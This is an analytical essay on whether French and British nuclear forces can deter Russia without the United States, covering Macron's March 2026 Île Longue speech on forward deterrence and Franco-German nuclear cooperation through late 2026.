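France and Britain built their nuclear forces to punish a nuclear attack on their own territory. Ifri points out that a nuclear power can easily convince others that it would retaliate for such an attack. Freedman, an emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, concludes that either force could survive a first strike and still do massive damage in Russia. For now, one surviving submarine is probably enough to do this, but missile defence could make it harder. Defence Matters reports that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence institute in London, sees a risk of much stronger defences around Moscow in the coming decade.

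France and Britain could threaten to use nuclear weapons first if Russia invaded an ally such as Estonia or Poland with conventional forces, or to retaliate if Russia used a nuclear weapon against one. During the Cold War, Europeans questioned whether the United States would risk New York to defend Hamburg. The equivalent question for France, posed in an essay in War on the Rocks, is why anyone should believe that it would risk Paris by destroying St Petersburg for the sake of Tallinn or Warsaw.

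One answer is that a Russian invasion of the Baltic states would affect France too. *French Forward Deterrence* (2026), published by ICDS, a research institute in Tallinn, acknowledges that France has given these states no explicit guarantee. But an invasion would damage NATO's credibility and set a precedent that Russia could follow elsewhere in Europe. France also has more than 350 soldiers in Estonia, who would be caught in the fighting. This reasoning is stronger for the conquest of Poland, which would bring Russian troops to the German border, than for the loss of one Estonian town.

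Allies are even harder to convince than Russia. Denis Healey's rule was that a five per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans takes ninety-five per cent. Simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose Russian leaders value the conquest of Estonia at 1 and the loss of Moscow and St Petersburg at 100. A five per cent chance of retaliation means an expected loss of 5, which is five times the gain, so they should not attack. But if Russia attacks anyway, through recklessness or misjudgement, Estonians face a 95 per cent chance that nobody will retaliate.

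A nuclear commitment must also be tolerable to the country that makes it, and NATO has sometimes found it harder to balance this with reassuring allies than to convince the adversary (Luebkemeier 2025). Stationing more troops in Estonia, for example, would reassure Estonians because it would make it harder for a French president to stay out of a war.

Santoro and Glosserman (2016) disputed Healey's ratio in *Healey is Wrong*, arguing that allies already trusted American promises and that the real problem was adversaries, who were making gains too small to provoke a war. Their claim about allies is harder to defend now. Between January and March 2025, the share of people who considered the United States a reliable NATO ally fell by more than 20 percentage points in Britain, Germany and Poland, according to polling that Bunde and colleagues cite.

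The same arsenal deters Russia less when the prize is small, because the threat to use it is less believable. Suppose Russia wants only a town, which it values at 0.2 on a scale where nuclear retaliation would be a loss of 100. If its leaders put the chance of retaliation over a town at one in a thousand, their expected loss is 0.1. That is less than the town is worth to them, so the threat does not deter them.

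### One town and one warning shot

Suppose Russian troops seize a town in eastern Estonia, and Russia then detonates one low-yield nuclear weapon over the Baltic Sea, killing few people, to warn NATO against retaking the town. Bunde and colleagues imagine a similar crisis, in which Russia makes demands of a NATO ally and detonates a nuclear weapon at sea while the United States is busy in Asia. The table shows the most suitable nuclear response available to each possible protector, based on the force estimates given earlier.

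| | United States | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | B61-12 bomb | ASMPA-R cruise missile | Trident missile |
| Yield in kilotons | 0.3 to 50 | up to 300 | about 100, possibly less |
| Delivered by | fighter based in Europe | Rafale fighter | missile submarine |
| Cost of using one | one of 100 to 120 bombs in Europe | one of about 50 missiles | may reveal the only boat on patrol |
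| Main force held back | about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads | about 80 warheads on a full submarine | the rest of about 40 warheads on the same boat |

An American president could reply at roughly the level Russia had chosen. NATO adopted this approach, called flexible response, in the 1960s, and Healey helped to devise it. In an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH, he described it as fighting with conventional weapons until NATO risked being overrun, then introducing nuclear weapons in stages so that the Russians could stop at each one. Dropping a B61-12 bomb, set to a low yield, on a Russian military target would be one such stage. Because the bomb would come from a fighter based in Europe, Russian commanders would have some reason to believe that a strategic attack had not begun. The United States also has submarine missiles with warheads of about 8 kilotons, and because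 it has 14 missile submarines, it could accept revealing the position of one by firing.

The French reply would probably be much larger. The French warhead has a yield of 300 kilotons, twenty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, though some sources suggest that it has lower settings. The size would matter less if the president chose an empty target. But French doctrine allows for only one warning strike, and if Russia kept the town, the next step would be to threaten Russian cities. According to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), this rigidity would also be a weakness if France dispersed its nuclear aircraft abroad. Russia could destroy them one at a time, since the loss of a single aircraft would hardly justify a nuclear reply. The institute considers this a minor problem because the French force is meant to complement NATO's existing deterrent, but it would be a bigger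 problem if the Americans had gone.

Britain is in a worse position than France because a Trident launch would probably reveal the location of its only nuclear-armed submarine at sea, according to *Building a Euro Deterrent*, a Strategic Simplicity article by Pranay Vaddi and Vipin Narang, who worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration. A prime minister who ordered a limited strike to warn Russia over Estonia would endanger the force that protects London. Vaddi and Narang consider a limited strike from a submarine almost unusable for either country.

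In this example, the lack of limited options matters more than the total number of warheads. If France and Britain doubled their arsenals to about 1,000 warheads of the present types, they would still have to choose between a reply that was too large and no nuclear reply at all. Twenty low-yield warheads on cruise missiles would give them a limited option.

The size of the arsenals matters if Russia answers a French nuclear reply with another strike. Russia has about 1,800 warheads for shorter-range weapons, so France could not keep up a limited exchange for long. Neither France nor Britain could destroy enough of Russia's forces, or intercept enough of its missiles, to limit the damage if the exchange grew. In Strategic Simplicity, Vaddi and Narang conclude that both would have strong reasons to "sit out" a nuclear conflict and that Russia, knowing this, might use nuclear weapons early.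 Low-yield weapons would give a French president a plausible first reply, but they would not solve the problem of how to respond if Russia struck again.

### The case for small arsenals

Freedman objects to judging the two forces by such a crisis. He argues that Russia could reach that town only if it had first defeated Ukraine and rebuilt its army, while the Europeans had done little to improve theirs. The Europeans would also have to lack a better plan than holding the line where Russia attacks. And Russian leaders would have to see a small nuclear strike as low-risk, although Putin has not risked one against Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Davis and Erästö, researchers associated with SIPRI, also call a Russian land grab in the Baltic highly improbable, because the drawbacks would clearly outweigh the military gains. These are good reasons to think the crisis unlikely, but Estonians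 plan for it, so governments that want to reassure them have to plan for it too.

The stronger part of Freedman's case is the argument, long made by French governments, that a small force can do unacceptable damage. A Russian leader facing the 40 or so warheads on one British submarine would take little comfort in the fact that the United States could have fired ten times as many. Vaddi and Narang say that the United States built a larger arsenal than it needed for itself to protect its allies. Freedman attributes the arsenal's size to the arms race and to the US Air Force's wish to cover every possible target. He argues that once the Soviet Union could retaliate, no number of American weapons could make the guarantee certain. Soviet leaders were cautious because an American president might use nuclear weapons anyway, and he thinks French and British forces can create the same fear.

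Shared geography may make that fear more reasonable. Freedman quotes the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, who suggests that Russia might find a European power's threat more credible than a distant protector's. France would have to live with the consequences of a Russian victory in a way the United States would not. But closeness also exposes France to the many Russian weapons that cannot reach America, and Tallinn is less than half as far from Moscow as from Paris. In *A hole in the nuclear umbrella*, Desmaele and Cooper (2026) ask why trading Paris or London for Tallinn should sound any more plausible than trading New York for Paris. Geography probably makes France more likely to fight for Estonia, but it is much less clear that it makes France more likely to use nuclear weapons first.

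Freedman accepts that the French and British forces cannot fully replace the American one. He expects them to provide only limited deterrence against a conventional attack, but more against Russian nuclear use. He wants Europeans to build conventional forces strong enough that they would never have to use nuclear weapons first.

### Replying without nuclear weapons

If Europe had such forces, it could answer the warning shot over the Baltic without a nuclear strike. Brookings' *‘Reasonable sufficiency’ should guide Europe’s search for nuclear deterrence* proposes long-range conventional attacks on valuable Russian targets, including the high command, and argues that France and Britain need no more warheads. Desmaele and Cooper would aim at airfields, supply hubs and arms factories. They rule out attacks on Russia's leaders or strategic nuclear forces, which could push Moscow towards the nuclear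 war Europe was trying to avoid. Their restraint seems wiser, because Russian leaders who thought they were about to die would have little reason to delay using nuclear weapons.

Desmaele and Cooper also doubt that a nuclear war could stay limited. They note that during the Cold War, the Soviet General Staff believed any major conflict in Europe would probably end in mutual nuclear devastation, and West German officials complained that a "theatre" nuclear war would feel strategic to the people living there. Joe Biden said he did not think a leader could easily use a tactical nuclear weapon without causing Armageddon. His administration reportedly rehearsed answering a Russian tactical strike with conventional forces alone. Even a president with many low-yield weapons might therefore choose not to use them, so the lack of such weapons in the European arsenals seems less serious.

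The dispute then depends on whether Europeans could fight well enough without the Americans. In 1969 Healey told Parliament that the forces needed to deter an all-out attack without nuclear weapons were "beyond the realm of practical possibility" (Hansard, 1969). Desmaele and Cooper argue that the balance has since reversed, leaving Russia with a local advantage only in some areas, particularly near the Baltic states. That exception weakens their argument, because the hardest test would come in the Baltic states.

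Dolzikova (2026) is less confident in a RUSI paper, *Nuclear deterrence in shifting Euro-Atlantic security architecture*. Russia has more ground troops than Europe and far more long-range weapons. NATO's air power now makes up for this, but it depends on American systems to suppress Russian air defences. If the United States withdrew its conventional forces along with its nuclear guarantee, Europe would lose much of its ability to respond without nuclear weapons just when it needed to. New European missiles could eventually restore that ability, and they would be more useful than a 300-kiloton warhead for retaking an Estonian town. But Russia could respond to them with a second nuclear strike, so Europe would still need a nuclear force to back them up.

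### Proposals for limited British and French weapons

Dolzikova therefore recommends conventional and nuclear changes together. Her first priorities are to keep the United States engaged and to have allies without nuclear weapons buy missile defences and long-range conventional missiles. In the longer term, she wants Britain and France to consider more flexible nuclear forces. For Britain, this could mean bringing back a substrategic weapon, one meant for a limited strike. The aim would be to convince Moscow that it could not control what followed a limited incursion or nuclear strike. Dolzikova does not propose a common bomb, and she told Bloomberg in *Europe Talks Nuclear Weapons After US Delivers Reality Check* that she did not think a pan-European deterrent was feasible.

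Bunde and colleagues list some options for greater flexibility. France could build more cruise missiles, some with lower-yield warheads, and add a third squadron of about 20 nuclear-capable Rafales. Each country could build another submarine to keep two at sea at all times, making it less dangerous to reveal one. Britain could develop its own air-launched warhead, but the group considers this much harder than adding warheads for its existing missiles. It suggests that Britain work with France on the missile to carry the new warhead.

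Britain could use a weapon of this kind without American permission, unlike the bombs for its F-35As. But the weapon would compete for money with the conventional forces that almost everyone in this debate wants Europe to build first. Desmaele and Cooper think that splitting the budget would weaken conventional defence and increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. That risk is real, but a small British or French force would only have to make Russian leaders think that Britain or France might respond to a Russian nuclear warning shot. It would not have to match Russia's shorter-range arsenal.

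In February 2026 neither France nor Britain appeared to be developing weapons or plans for limited nuclear use, according to Bunde and colleagues. France could do so faster than Britain because it designs its own warheads and has a reserve of nuclear material. But a French president would first have to give up the doctrine that nuclear weapons are never for fighting a limited war.

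## Macron's Île Longue speech of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, Macron spoke at Île Longue, the missile submarine base in Brittany, in front of a submarine about to leave on patrol. He refused to abandon the doctrine that French nuclear weapons are solely strategic. He announced that France would build more warheads, stop publishing how many it had, and begin a policy he called *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. The speech gave European governments the framework he had promised them in May 2025. French presidents customarily give one major speech on nuclear deterrence each term, and Euronews (2026) reported that officials had planned this one long before the war with Iran that was then spreading.

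### What stayed the same

In the speech, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026), Macron again ruled out sharing the president's final decision to use nuclear weapons, or the planning or execution of their use. He also did not ask partners to pay for the weapons. Fayet (2026) reports in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen* that Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, said soon afterwards that increases in the French defence budget would cover the new warheads.

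France's vital interests also remain undefined. Macron said that they covered mainland France and its overseas territories but did not stop at its borders. Fayet notes that earlier speeches had not mentioned the overseas territories, and she connects the addition with Chinese threats to some of them, such as New Caledonia, and with the dispute over Greenland. On Europe, Macron asked whether the survival of France's closest partners could be at stake without affecting its vital interests. He clearly implied that it could not, but asking the question committed him to less than a statement would have.

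Macron also kept the option of a single nuclear warning strike. The French Ministry of Armed Forces describes the warning as optional, so an attacker could not count on one before France used its full force. Macron again rejected graduated nuclear retaliation and said France would not return to the tactical weapons it gave up under President François Mitterrand. If Russia seized an Estonian town and fired its own nuclear warning shot, a French president would have the same few choices as before the speech.

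Fayet points out that Macron did not use the familiar phrases "unacceptable damage", "strict sufficiency" or "centres of power". Most presidents since 2001 had named an enemy's centres of power as France's targets, and she thinks this omission could mean that France has widened its choice of targets. The omission of "unacceptable damage" probably means little, because the ministry and Vautrin both used the phrase again after the speech.

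### How forward deterrence would work

Macron described forward deterrence as a gradual process, and the French Ministry of Armed Forces says it will adapt the options to each partner. The process starts with consultation, and Macron named eight countries that had agreed to talks: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. By June the ministry had added Norway. France would set up a political body with each country, modelled on the Nuclear Steering Group it runs with Britain. Officials would compare intelligence on the threat, arrange dedicated communications and try to agree on how a war might escalate, especially while it was still conventional.

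Fayet hopes that these bodies will also discuss the situations in which France might use nuclear weapons. Such discussions would be more useful than visits to French bases for an ally trying to work out whether French weapons protect it. She also warns that so many separate dialogues could overload the officials who run them.

Allies could then contribute conventional forces to French nuclear exercises, for example by sending fighters to escort the French bombers, as the RAF did in October 2026. Macron said that visits to strategic sites and joint exercises could begin before the end of the year. Fayet thinks partners might even help with the manoeuvres that let a missile submarine disappear into the ocean. France could also hold some of its activities abroad as a signal to an adversary. The most ambitious step is to send parts of the French strategic air forces to allied countries temporarily.

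In return, Macron wants allies to strengthen Europe's conventional defences. The French term is *épaulement*, the support that conventional and nuclear forces give each other. He pointed out that missiles had recently fallen on countries with nuclear weapons, and said Europe could one day be in a similar position. A president with no good conventional response to such an attack would have to choose between accepting the damage and threatening nuclear war. Macron asked for help in three areas:

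- **Early warning.** France and Germany lead JEWEL, a project to detect and track missiles with satellites and radars. Vautrin says in the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity* that France is already developing a radar for it, called Nostradamus, and that a shared command centre would send alerts to all the partners.
- **Air defence.** Macron promoted the SAMP/T NG, a system that can intercept aircraft and some ballistic missiles. France plans to spend €6.9 billion on air defence between 2024 and 2030, including €1.6 billion that it added in 2026.
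- **Long-range strike.** Under an initiative called ELSA, France, Germany and Britain would develop conventional missiles of very long range. France has added €1.2 billion to its own budget for such weapons.

Much of the conventional support did not yet exist when Macron spoke. Fayet wrote in April that ELSA had not got beyond letters of intent and that JEWEL was at an early stage. France was not developing a land-based long-range conventional missile because the government had not yet chosen between two rival designs. Allies could join French exercises in 2026, but they would not be able to provide most of the conventional support for years.

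### Whether warheads would travel with the aircraft

Macron spoke of a "déploiement de circonstances, d'éléments de forces stratégiques", meaning a deployment of parts of the strategic forces when circumstances called for it. He did not say that nuclear warheads would leave France, but some newspapers and agencies read this into his words. KSAT's headline, for example, was *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026). According to a commentary from Ifri, the French phrase implies a deployment only in a crisis, and the English word "temporary" loses this meaning, perhaps deliberately.

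Fayet, who interviewed French officials that month, writes that the plan does not rule out sending nuclear-armed Rafales to an ally. They might go on alert there, for example, to show an adversary that France was getting ready. She excludes permanent storage of the weapons and says the host would not need special facilities. France could also keep its rule against flying aircraft with nuclear weapons in peacetime.

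In the ministry's description of how France would prepare its nuclear aircraft in a crisis, crews would first gather the Rafales at their nuclear bases and arm them with ASMPA-R cruise missiles. A "possible redeployment" would follow, and then the order to take off. This sequence suggests that the aircraft could move while armed. But the same steps were already in the *Dossier préparatoire au discours du Président de la République*, which the ministry published before Macron announced forward deterrence, so the redeployment might only be to another French base.

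The plan's military purpose is a better reason to think that warheads would travel with the aircraft in a serious crisis. A Rafale that had escaped to Poland without its missile would have to fly back to France to collect one, and Russia might already have destroyed the base where it was stored.

### Why France wants to disperse its aircraft

France's land-based nuclear Rafales operate mainly from Saint-Dizier in the east, Avord in the centre and Istres in the south. An enemy could hope to destroy most of them by hitting these three bases, possibly with conventional missiles. Macron compared dispersing the aircraft to submarines disappearing into the ocean and said the aircraft could form an "archipelago of forces" across the continent.

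Suppose France sent 20 of its 40 land-based Rafales to ten allied airfields, two to each. Russia would then have to watch and attack 13 bases instead of three. It would also have to attack every host country, which would bring any that were not already fighting into the war. Aircraft based further east would need less tanker support to reach Russia.

Bases further east are within range of more Russian weapons, and a pair of aircraft on a borrowed airfield would probably be less well protected than a squadron at home. FIIA worried that Russia could destroy such aircraft one at a time without provoking a nuclear response. The plan therefore depends partly on the air defences and early warning that Macron asked allies to provide.

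The table compares forward deterrence with NATO nuclear sharing.

| | NATO nuclear sharing | French forward deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons in host countries in peacetime | 100 to 120 American bombs | none |
| Aircraft and crews for the nuclear strike | mostly the host's own | French |
| Who decides on use | American president | French president |
| What an ally can refuse | its aircraft and crews | its airfields and conventional support |
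| Consultation | Nuclear Planning Group | a separate body with each partner |

Allies would have a smaller role in the French plan than in nuclear sharing, and Macron did not say whether a host government could stop a Rafale on its territory from taking off for a nuclear strike. But France would never hand over a weapon, even in war, so the plan avoids some states' main legal objection to nuclear sharing.

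Macron presented forward deterrence as an addition to NATO's nuclear mission. A country such as Belgium could host American bombs all year and French aircraft in a crisis. If the United States withdrew its bombs, however, no French nuclear weapons would replace them until a French president decided to send some.

### More warheads and fewer published figures

Macron said he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. He gave no number or date, though Fayet reports that Vautrin spoke of producing the new warheads by 2030.

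France has dismantled the plants that made uranium and plutonium for its weapons, so it has to reuse material from old warheads. It should have plenty, since its Cold War arsenal was about twice as large as the present one. Warheads also need tritium, a radioactive gas that must be replenished because half of it decays every 12 years. France has started making tritium again with the help of the civilian nuclear power station at Civaux.

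Macron did not say which missiles the new warheads were for, and he announced no extra submarines or aircraft. Fayet thinks France could either put more warheads on each M51 submarine missile or build more ASMPA-R cruise missiles, which carry one each. France's 48 M51s carry an average of five warheads each, according to public estimates. Adding a sixth warhead to each would raise the total stockpile from about 290 to about 338. Doubling the number of cruise missiles would add about 50 warheads.

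These choices would have different effects even though the totals are similar. Extra warheads on submarines would strengthen the threat of massive retaliation and make a strike harder for missile defences to stop. Extra cruise missiles would allow France to arm aircraft abroad without leaving too few missiles at home, which was one of Macron's conditions in 2025. France would still lack a low-yield option unless it also designed a smaller warhead.

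Outsiders may not learn which France has chosen, because Macron also ended the publication of stockpile figures. He said this would cut short all speculation, though secrecy seems more likely to encourage it. In its February dossier, the ministry still mentioned three sets of 16 M51s and said that each missile could carry several warheads. It left both details out of the June edition and replaced "invulnerability" with "robustness" in its description of the submarine force, without explanation.

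Macron said that a single French submarine carried nearly a thousand times the power of the first nuclear bombs. By public estimates, a fully loaded submarine carries roughly 80 warheads of 100 kilotons each, which together have only about 530 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The warheads may be more powerful or more numerous than outsiders think, or Macron may have rounded up for effect.

Fayet is ambivalent about the secrecy over the size of France's arsenal. It keeps adversaries uncertain and gives France more room to negotiate in any future arms control talks. But France used to report its numbers to the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its openness allowed it to criticise governments that were hiding theirs. It has now given up that advantage while its arsenal is growing, which will anger states that already complain about the lack of disarmament. France still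 publishes its doctrine and the general make-up of its forces.

### The reasons for more warheads

Macron gave four reasons for the increase: improvements in rivals' defences, the rise of regional powers, the possibility of adversaries acting together, and the spread of nuclear weapons. He denied that France was entering an arms race and said it needed only to be certain of doing irreparable damage to any enemy or combination of enemies.

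The phrase "combination of enemies" matters for the size of the arsenal. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces interview, Vautrin linked the increase to closer cooperation between Russia, North Korea and China. A force that could devastate Russia might have little left to deter China. Fayet suggests that an alignment between Russia and China could lead France to plan for more targets. She also supposes that a larger arsenal would help reassure allies, although French officials have always refused to link its size to the protection of Europe.

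French officials explain missile defence more fully than any other reason for the increase. Macron said that China and Russia were developing increasingly sophisticated systems to protect their territory, and that the United States was following the same logic with Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. In its June brochure, the French Ministry of Armed Forces attributes the increase to more complex threats and to the advances it expects in defensive technology. The ministry had not given this explanation in February, when the increase was still secret.

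The ministry maintains that missiles will always prevail over missile defences. French missiles combine speed, manoeuvre, stealth, jamming and decoys. The M51 travels through space, while the ASMPA-R flies within the atmosphere and can drop to a very low altitude, so a defence built against one would not necessarily stop the other.

The claim that the sword will always prevail over the shield seems to conflict with the decision to build more warheads because shields are improving. The two are consistent if the sword prevails partly through extra warheads, since a defence has a limited number of interceptors. But "always" is a prediction about technology that nobody has built yet. The ministry is more cautious in its own preparations. It models future defences and invests in critical fields to limit the risk of a technological surprise.

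None of these French texts mentions artificial intelligence. Macron referred to adversaries' new technologies and weapons, and the ministry to technological surprise, but neither discussed whether AI could help an enemy find submarines or intercept warheads. French planners may have studied this in secret. In public, they have justified the larger arsenal by pointing to the growth of missile defences in general.

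### The M51.3 missile

France had begun to replace its submarine missiles before Macron spoke. The M51.3, the third version of the M51, entered service on 24 October 2025, according to Naval News' *France’s M51.3 Submarine Launched Ballistic Missile enters operational service*. It carries a new warhead, the TNO-2, which Macron said was optimised to penetrate all defences.

The missile also has a new third stage, whereas earlier versions of the M51 used one derived from an older missile (Linnemann, 2026, *M51.3*). Unofficial estimates put the new missile's range at more than 9,500 kilometres, compared with more than 9,000 for its predecessor. A longer range lets a submarine hide in a larger area of ocean while staying within reach of its targets.

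The M51.3 flew in a qualification test in November 2023, from a range near Biscarrosse on the Atlantic coast (Defense-Aerospace's *France Commissions M51.3 Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile*). A submarine first fired one on the morning of 6 October 2026, almost a year after the missile entered service. *Le Vigilant* launched it without a nuclear warhead off the coast of Brittany, and it came down in the North Atlantic, hundreds of kilometres from any land.

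Macron watched the missile launch from a frigate and told the crew he thought the message had been received "loud and clear" wherever it needed to be. He had been warning about Russian threats and sabotage for weeks. The navy also had a more routine purpose, to check that *Le Vigilant* could fire the M51 again after a long refit, according to Blick's *Macron assiste à un tir de missile nucléaire* (2026).

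The launch is good evidence that a French submarine can fire the missile, but it did not test whether the warheads could get through Russian defences, because nobody tried to intercept them.

### A turning point or an updated Gaullist policy

Analysts disagree about how much the speech changed. CSIS calls it a watershed for the continent's security because Macron turned an idea that had meant little in practice to allies into a plan for military operations. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, also sees a turning point in France's posture but argues that Macron left de Gaulle's foundations in place. The Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* stresses that many parts of the doctrine are unchanged and treats the plan as a realistic complement to NATO's deterrent. Macron called it a major change but claimed that de Gaulle had had the same intuition.

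Fayet partly agrees with both views. She considers forward deterrence a much more concrete step than the dialogues Macron had offered since 2020, and the larger arsenal a major turning point. But she insists that France has not opened a nuclear umbrella over Europe or over any list of countries, and that the principles of 1972 still apply. Her reading fits the text of the speech best, because Macron changed what French forces may do with allies and how many warheads they will have, but not what France has promised to defend.

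The most serious objection is that a promise without automatic action is no guarantee. Macron agreed that there would be no guarantee in the strict sense, and said a rigid one would be unwise because it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. He added that other nuclear alliances do not have one either.

Macron was right about the other alliances. No treaty obliges an American president to use nuclear weapons to defend Estonia, and the United States has always kept the right to decide at the time. The American guarantee rests instead on a public commitment of US nuclear forces to the defence of NATO allies, and on the nuclear bombs and troops that the United States keeps in Europe. France says only that its own vital interests extend into Europe, and will not say how far. Fayet explains that France would be defending its own interests abroad, not its allies'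 interests as such, and expects that some partners may find this hard to accept.

The French Ministry of Armed Forces says that the European reach of France's vital interests is not limited to the countries taking part in Macron's plan, because there can be no "two-speed" Europe. This keeps countries that were not on Macron's list, such as Estonia, from looking abandoned. It also means that Poland and the other participants cannot treat their place on the list as proof that France would use nuclear weapons to defend them.

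Forward deterrence could still make Russian leaders more cautious. If French crews and armed Rafales were on a Polish airfield, an attack on Poland could kill French personnel and destroy part of France's nuclear force, and a French president would find it much harder to stay out of the war. But the aircraft would arrive only if the president chose to send them during a crisis. If the president hesitated, Russian and Polish leaders would both see the doubt about France's commitment that the plan was meant to remove.

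## Germany's part in the French plan, March to December 2026

On the day of the Île Longue speech, Macron and Merz issued a joint declaration that brought Germany into forward deterrence. A year earlier, as an opposition leader, Merz had asked whether French and British nuclear protection could cover Germany. By early December 2026, French nuclear-capable aircraft had visited a German air base and practised refuelling alongside German fighters. German forces did not yet appear to have joined a French nuclear exercise, although both governments had promised they would do so that year.

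### From private talks to a steering group

The two governments had been talking in private for months before the declaration. On 29 January 2026 Merz said that European countries were discussing a joint nuclear umbrella, but insisted that "Germany will not possess nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association. In February he confirmed, in an article for *Foreign Affairs* and at the Munich Security Conference, that Germany was in talks with France. OSW's *Germany and nuclear deterrence* (2026) lists his conditions for any arrangement: it had to complement NATO nuclear sharing, respect Germany's obligations under international law, strengthen the European part of NATO and avoid dividing Europe into zones with different levels of security. The French armed forces ministry also wanted to avoid such a division.

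The declaration of 2 March met these conditions, at least on paper. In *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the leaders said their cooperation would add to NATO's nuclear deterrence, not replace it. They said European security relied on American extended deterrence, including the American bombs in Europe, and on the French and British forces. They also promised a high-ranking nuclear steering group, German conventional forces in French nuclear exercises, joint visits to strategic sites, and work with European partners on conventional weapons. The first concrete steps were to follow within the year.

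The French president and the German chancellor chair the Franco-German steering group, and their foreign and defence ministries take part. The group formally ranks higher than the Franco-British one, which officials lead. But it has less to coordinate, because Germany, unlike Britain, has no nuclear forces to coordinate with France's.

The leaders described the group's work more narrowly in July than in March. In March they said it would conduct a "doctrinal dialogue" and consult on the right mix of conventional forces, missile defence and French nuclear weapons. Read literally, this gave Germany a voice in what nuclear forces France should have. In July, the two governments said in *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that their confidential consultations would focus on how conventional forces, long-range strike and missile defence fit together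 with nuclear deterrence. The doctrinal dialogue could still cover the circumstances in which France might use nuclear weapons, but neither text mentions targets or gives Germany a right to be consulted before France uses those weapons.

### French Rafales at Nörvenich

The first visible cooperation was an exercise on 16 July. According to OSW, the steering group planned it, and two French Rafales, two German Eurofighters and an Airbus A330 tanker took part. The crews practised aerial refuelling but did not simulate using nuclear weapons. The next day Macron and Merz met at Nörvenich, a Eurofighter base near Cologne, where Macron said that a German air base had hosted a nuclear-capable Rafale for the first time (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*).

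In their joint conclusions, the French and German governments said that the Rafales at Nörvenich came from France's Strategic Air Forces, the command responsible for air-launched nuclear weapons, and called their deployment the first operational step in the cooperation. But *German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the French armed forces ministry said the exercise of 16 July was conventional and used no nuclear forces. Both statements can be true if aircraft from nuclear squadrons flew a conventional mission. France was showing which aircraft it might send in a crisis without suggesting that it had sent nuclear weapons.

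Refuelling is a modest skill to practise, but a French nuclear raid would depend on it. German fighters could also escort the Rafales much further if they could use the same tankers. The visit gave German ground crews some experience of receiving the aircraft, though a few Rafales visiting for a summit are a poor test of whether Nörvenich could support them during a war.

The meeting also had a political purpose, as the first high-level defence meeting between the two countries since the collapse of their joint fighter project, the Future Combat Air System, which had left ill feeling between French and German companies. When Germany was close to abandoning the fighter, De Weck, Ricken and colleagues had called the nuclear question the key one for European defence integration. Nuclear cooperation was in one way easier than the fighter, because the two countries did not have to agree on which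 company would build what. Macron said he saw Germany playing a "vanguard role" in European deterrence.

### The nuclear exercise

At a news conference on 17 July, Merz said that German conventional forces would take part in a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. Politico had reported the day before that the exercise would be Poker, the simulated raid that British officials observed in December 2025, and that it would take place in September. Most of France's nuclear-capable Rafales take part in Poker, carrying unarmed versions of their cruise missile. The aircraft refuel, enter simulated enemy airspace and practise firing.

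France did hold Poker in September. The Greek website Onalert, relaying an account from the French newspaper Le Parisien in *Άσκηση POKER* (Σταύρου, 2026), describes Rafales flying low to avoid radar while Mirage 2000s and other aircraft protected them from enemy fighters. It mentions no German aircraft. On 25 October the German defence journalist Thomas Wiegold wrote in *Merkposten* (Wiegold, 2026) that, as far as was publicly known, Germany had not yet held an exercise with France like the one the British had just completed. There seems to have been no public report of one since. Germans may have observed the September exercise, or taken part without either government announcing it, but governments that want to deter Russia have little reason to hide such a step.

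Britain had moved ahead of Germany five days before Wiegold wrote, when RAF Typhoons began escorting Rafales in the exercise Rummy. An analyst quoted in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (Ruitenberg, 2026) called this "a revolution for the Strategic Air Forces", which had operated in complete autonomy since the 1960s. Britain and France took about fifteen months to get from the Northwood Declaration to Rummy, which makes the German delay less surprising. Merz and Macron had allowed less than ten months from their own declaration, and German crews had less experience of working with French nuclear forces. With four Poker exercises a year, France and Germany could still keep their promise in December.

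If Germany joins, it could escort the Rafales, as the British did, or help with refuelling, surveillance or attacks on air defences. Merz has not said publicly which of these tasks Germany would take on.

### Why Germany offers conventional forces

France did not ask Germany to pay for warheads and would not let it help decide whether to use them. Each position makes the other easier to maintain. If German taxpayers paid for French warheads, members of the German parliament would reasonably ask what they protected and who could order their use. To answer, a French president would have to give up either the ambiguity about France's vital interests or sole control of the weapons.

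The arrangement also suits Germany. Flatoff reports that the government's first defence strategy, published in April 2026, set the goal of having the strongest conventional army in Europe. A chancellor can use German missiles and air defences for any purpose, including NATO operations in which France plays no part, whereas Germany could never control French warheads that it helped pay for. German conventional spending could still help the French nuclear force indirectly, because France would need to buy less of the conventional support itself.

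France and Germany say this support is meant to manage escalation "beneath the nuclear threshold". Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and fired conventional missiles at Bremerhaven, a German port where reinforcements were unloading. If Germany could neither stop the missiles nor strike back, it might soon ask France to threaten a nuclear attack over a damaged port. Russian leaders would probably not believe such a threat. Early warning would give people time to shelter and interceptor crews time to prepare. Air and missile defences would reduce the damage, and long-range missiles would let Germany attack the launchers or the airfields supporting them. Russia would then face a damaging response that did not require a French president to risk a nuclear attack on Paris.

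Most of this remains to be built. In July the two governments agreed to continue JEWEL, the early-warning project, and to bring in more partners. They agreed only to explore cooperation on defence against ballistic missiles. For long-range strike, they agreed to assess with Britain how to launch weapons with a range of about 2,500 kilometres on ballistic rockets, and to examine what ArianeGroup could offer. This Franco-German company builds France's M51 submarine missiles, so it already has much of the expertise. A missile with that range could reach Moscow from Nörvenich in western Germany, about 2,100 kilometres away.

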